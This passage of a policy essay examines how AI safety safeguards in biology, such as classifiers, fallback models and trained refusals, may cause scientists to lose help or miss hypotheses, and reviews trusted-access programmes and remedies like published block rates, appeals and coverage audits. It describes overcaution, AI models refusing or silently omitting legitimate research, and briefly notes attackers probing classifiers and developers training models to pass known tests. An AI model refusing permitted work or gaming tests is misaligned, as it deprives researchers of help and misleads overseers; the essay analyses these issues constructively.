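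The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) advises life scientists to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat analyses that matter. The advice is meant to support reproducibility, but the same records would also help reveal neglect. Journals could ask for them. For literature searches, journals could also ask how many papers were found, how many were excluded and why, as systematic reviewers usually report. Such rules may take time, since the scientists interviewed by Ai2 named developing and enforcing guidelines on AI use as a critical challenge. Even perfect reporting would cover only the studies that people finish, so it would miss cases like that of the student, who never submitted a paper on bat viruses.

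Government testers can examine a model before it affects anyone's research, but only if they have access to it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the UK's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5. The institute could probably measure lost research, since its staff worked on the study of filtered protein models. But testers who look mainly for dangerous abilities may count a refusal as a good result.

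Patient and advocacy groups don't need access to models to notice neglected research, because they start from an unanswered question. Residents near refineries noticed, without seeing any scientist's records, that nobody had studied short spikes in pollution. But such a group would struggle to tell whether AI tools, funding or fashion had caused the neglect. Many hypotheses also have no group to campaign for them, such as those about the student's bat virus, which has no patients yet.

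The developer therefore knows about the fallback, while a funder or patient group might notice the missing research. Someone would have to connect the missing research to the fallback. If the model leaves out a hypothesis, even the developer has no record of the omission. Outsiders learned about the silent safeguards of June 2026 from Anthropic's own disclosure, which suggests that we shouldn't rely on outsiders to detect hidden limits.

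### What trusted access restores

Trusted access is the main remedy available today for researchers who notice a restriction. The companies differ in what they change for approved users.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so approval can remove a classifier's blocks but can't undo the effects of safety training that both models share. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The small gap suggests that approval makes little difference to the average scientific task, but it could still make a large difference to virologists.

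OpenAI has gone further with GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained that version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and doesn't use automated monitors to block answers in real time. Instead, it vets customers, monitors their use and withdraws access if necessary. OpenAI still trains the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

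This approach changes the model's training as well as the filters around it, so it could correct kinds of caution that remain in Mythos. But a model that no longer refuses questions may still leave out hypotheses, and no one appears to have published a test comparing the range of ideas that either company's restricted and public models produce.

A more willing model doesn't necessarily know more about the restricted subject. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 53.3% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, compared with 44.1% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored 51.2%, compared with 53.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI explains that it did not train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology. These results date from June, and the company has since released GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

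OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. The Research tier is for advanced biology and includes the newest model. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. It uses an older model, with separate safeguards and stricter monitoring. Approval for Discovery doesn't give access to Research. OpenAI also has programmes that loosen the safeguards on its general models.

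| Programme | What approved users get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos models with reduced biology safeguards | Life scientists, subject to vetting |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | The models in the tier OpenAI approves | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan | GPT-Rosalind, but no way to connect it to their own software | Laboratories at US universities |
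| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work | Organisations with a suitable research purpose |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Select institutions with service agreements |

It's unclear how many scientists these programmes reach. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme it was setting up with the US government, but didn't say how many. In September, IntuitionLabs still described the programme as invite-only. Since then, Anthropic has invited researchers to apply. OpenAI describes the users of GPT-6 Rosalind Research only as "a limited set of approved Research organizations".

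On the same day in August, Anthropic did publish a number for a different programme, offering scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. Biologists and chemists could apply, but Anthropic said they would still be limited to its Opus models for their professional work. The number of subscriptions therefore doesn't measure how many virologists can use the best model for virology.

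### Who gets left out

People who work alone are the least likely to get access. Applicants to OpenAI's programme for its general models must have the authority to act for an organisation. The organisation must also agree to cover certain costs if someone breaks the rules and a third party is harmed. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers that necessary for safety or its business. A large university has lawyers and security staff to deal with these terms, but a small laboratory or a patient group that does its own research may not.

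Access also depends on location. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced the start of the Rosalind Academic Plan, which offers eligible laboratories sponsored access, but only US universities qualify. Eligible organisations elsewhere have been able to use the model since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but they need an Enterprise or Business agreement. The virologist in Taiwan who complained on OpenAI's forum would first have to persuade their university to buy an account, and it has no budget for one.

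Governments can also interrupt access. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time because of US export controls, and later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A laboratory that builds a long project around a restricted model risks both government interruption and changes to the company's own rules.

Free credits from Anthropic's AI for Science programme don't fill the gap, because the programme excludes residents of nine countries, including China, Iran, Russia and Sudan, and of the parts of Ukraine under Russian control. Anthropic also, sensibly, assesses every application for biosecurity risks, but a legitimate project that resembles weapons work could lose the credits as well as the AI's help.

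Researchers in some fields have no verification programme to apply to. Anthropic has programmes for the life sciences and computer security. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, so a security team can request the level of access that suits its work. The security programme covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos. Neither programme would help a psychologist who suspects that an assistant is leaving out a taboo explanation.

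The most basic limit is that a vetted user must already know which restricted question to ask. Applicants for GPT-Rosalind provide information about their research and intended use, and OpenAI's terms for its general models allow only the activities described in the approved application. Those activities can be as broad as biomedical research or vaccine development, so a virology laboratory doesn't have to list every hypothesis in advance. Approval helps the laboratory continue work it has already chosen.

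It does much less for someone who hasn't yet chosen a field. OpenAI considers GPT-Rosalind most valuable for early discovery and generating hypotheses, when a researcher is least able to write a detailed application. The doctoral student wanted to see whether bat viruses were worth pursuing, but an organisation's representative would have had to apply for access. OpenAI's *Request access* also requires an identity check with a government document. Once OpenAI approves an application, an owner or administrator at the organisation must accept the terms before anyone can start. Few students would ask their organisation to go through this process so they could explore one idea.

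### Remedies and their costs

The remedies differ in cost and in the kinds of neglect they could reveal. Nobody appears to have tested their effect on what scientists study, so the ratings below are estimates.

| Remedy | Cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visible safeguards | Low, though attackers can probe them | Large for blocked users, none for omitted hypotheses |
| False-positive rates by field | Low to moderate | Moderate, by showing which fields lose the most |
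| Public register of refused research requests | High | Small, because few scientists would want to contribute |
| Independent recurring tests | Moderate | Large, if they cover omissions as well as refusals |
| Appeals | Moderate | Small overall, but important to those who win |
| Using several models | Low | Large for refusals, small for omissions the models share |
| Researcher access to logs | High | Potentially large, if researchers can link blocks to later work |

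Visible safeguards should come first because they require few resources and many of the other remedies, such as appeals, depend on them. A useful notice would name the subject that triggered the block, name the model that took over, and link to the right access programme. It wouldn't have to reveal the words that triggered the classifier.

A published false-positive rate is useful only if readers know which blocks it counts. Suppose virologists send 1,000 legitimate questions about viruses, and a classifier blocks 280 because the developer restricts dual-use work and 20 by mistake. The developer could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 2%, even though the virologists had lost help with 30% of their questions. The same problem arises in computer security, where Anthropic says its public models deliberately block most work while it tries to reduce false positives for secure coding.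 Developers should therefore publish mistaken and deliberate blocks separately for each field.

The numbers would not be very expensive to produce. By judging a random sample of 400 blocked requests in a field, specialists could estimate the share that looked legitimate to within about five percentage points. They would sometimes misjudge a request, but a rough figure for virology would be more useful than a precise average across all users.

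Companies have good reason to withhold some of this information. Someone who wants to get past a classifier could study a public list of blocked requests to learn which words to avoid. They could also learn this by experimenting with the model, but that is riskier because Anthropic, for example, can limit or end access for people it suspects of breaking its rules (*Usage Policy*, 2026).

This argument is a strong reason not to publish exact requests, but a much weaker reason not to publish totals. An attacker who knows that a classifier blocks 30% of legitimate questions about viruses still doesn't know how to phrase one that gets through. Virologists deciding whether to pay for the model would learn the most from the figure, as would anyone trying to find out which fields are losing help.

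A public register of refused requests would raise the security problem directly, and scientists would also object because a request often contains an unpublished idea that a competitor could use. An independent body could keep the full requests confidential and publish only a general description after a year or two, such as "how a bat virus enters cells". The register would still contain only refusals that someone noticed and reported. For most purposes, the developer's own totals would be more complete and cheaper.

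Appeals would be most useful to people with a project already under way. Companies currently review questions about their own decisions. OpenAI tells rejected applicants for GPT-Rosalind to follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact its support staff. Anthropic's decisions in its credits programme are final. A small outside panel, perhaps including a biosafety officer and a specialist in the applicant's field, could review disputed cases. If the panel published how many decisions it overturned in each field, appeals would also help people who hadn't appealed.

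Companies could also reward people for finding mistakes. Anthropic runs bug bounty programmes, in which outsiders report weaknesses in its classifiers. A similar bounty for reporting harmless scientific questions that a classifier blocks would give biologists a reason to report problems instead of moving on. The company would have to check the reports carefully, because an attacker might use the scheme to argue for weakening a safeguard.

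Access to logs is the most promising remedy, because researchers could use them to connect a block to what happened afterwards. The logs can't be published, since they contain private conversations and unpublished research. National statistics offices handle similar problems by letting approved researchers analyse confidential records in a secure system and checking that any results taken out can't identify anyone. An AI company could do the same with the logs of scientists who agreed to have their conversations linked to their later grants and papers. Researchers could then compare scientists whose questions had triggered a fallback with similar scientists whose questions had not.

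Such a study would take years, but a survey would be much quicker. A company could contact a random sample of scientists a month after a refusal or fallback and ask whether they had found help elsewhere, changed the question or dropped it. The answers would give a direct estimate of *s*, the share of users who find no substitute, and some idea of *d*, the drop in their work. With 400 replies, the estimate of *s* would be accurate to within about five percentage points if the people who replied were typical.

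Scientists who receive free credits from Anthropic must take part in surveys and interviews, and the company may publish anonymised results. Anthropic could easily add a question about dropped hypotheses. But it would miss scientists whose applications it had rejected and those who had stopped using Claude, so a funder or university should run a wider survey.

None of these records would reveal a hypothesis the model never mentioned. To find such omissions, independent testers would have to run coverage audits and repeat them whenever a developer changes a model or its safeguards. SecureBio's repeated tests have detected a large change in refusals within a week. Funders could pay for similar tests of omissions, and patient groups and specialists in several countries could help write the reference lists. The testers should keep some questions secret so developers can't train their models to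 pass.
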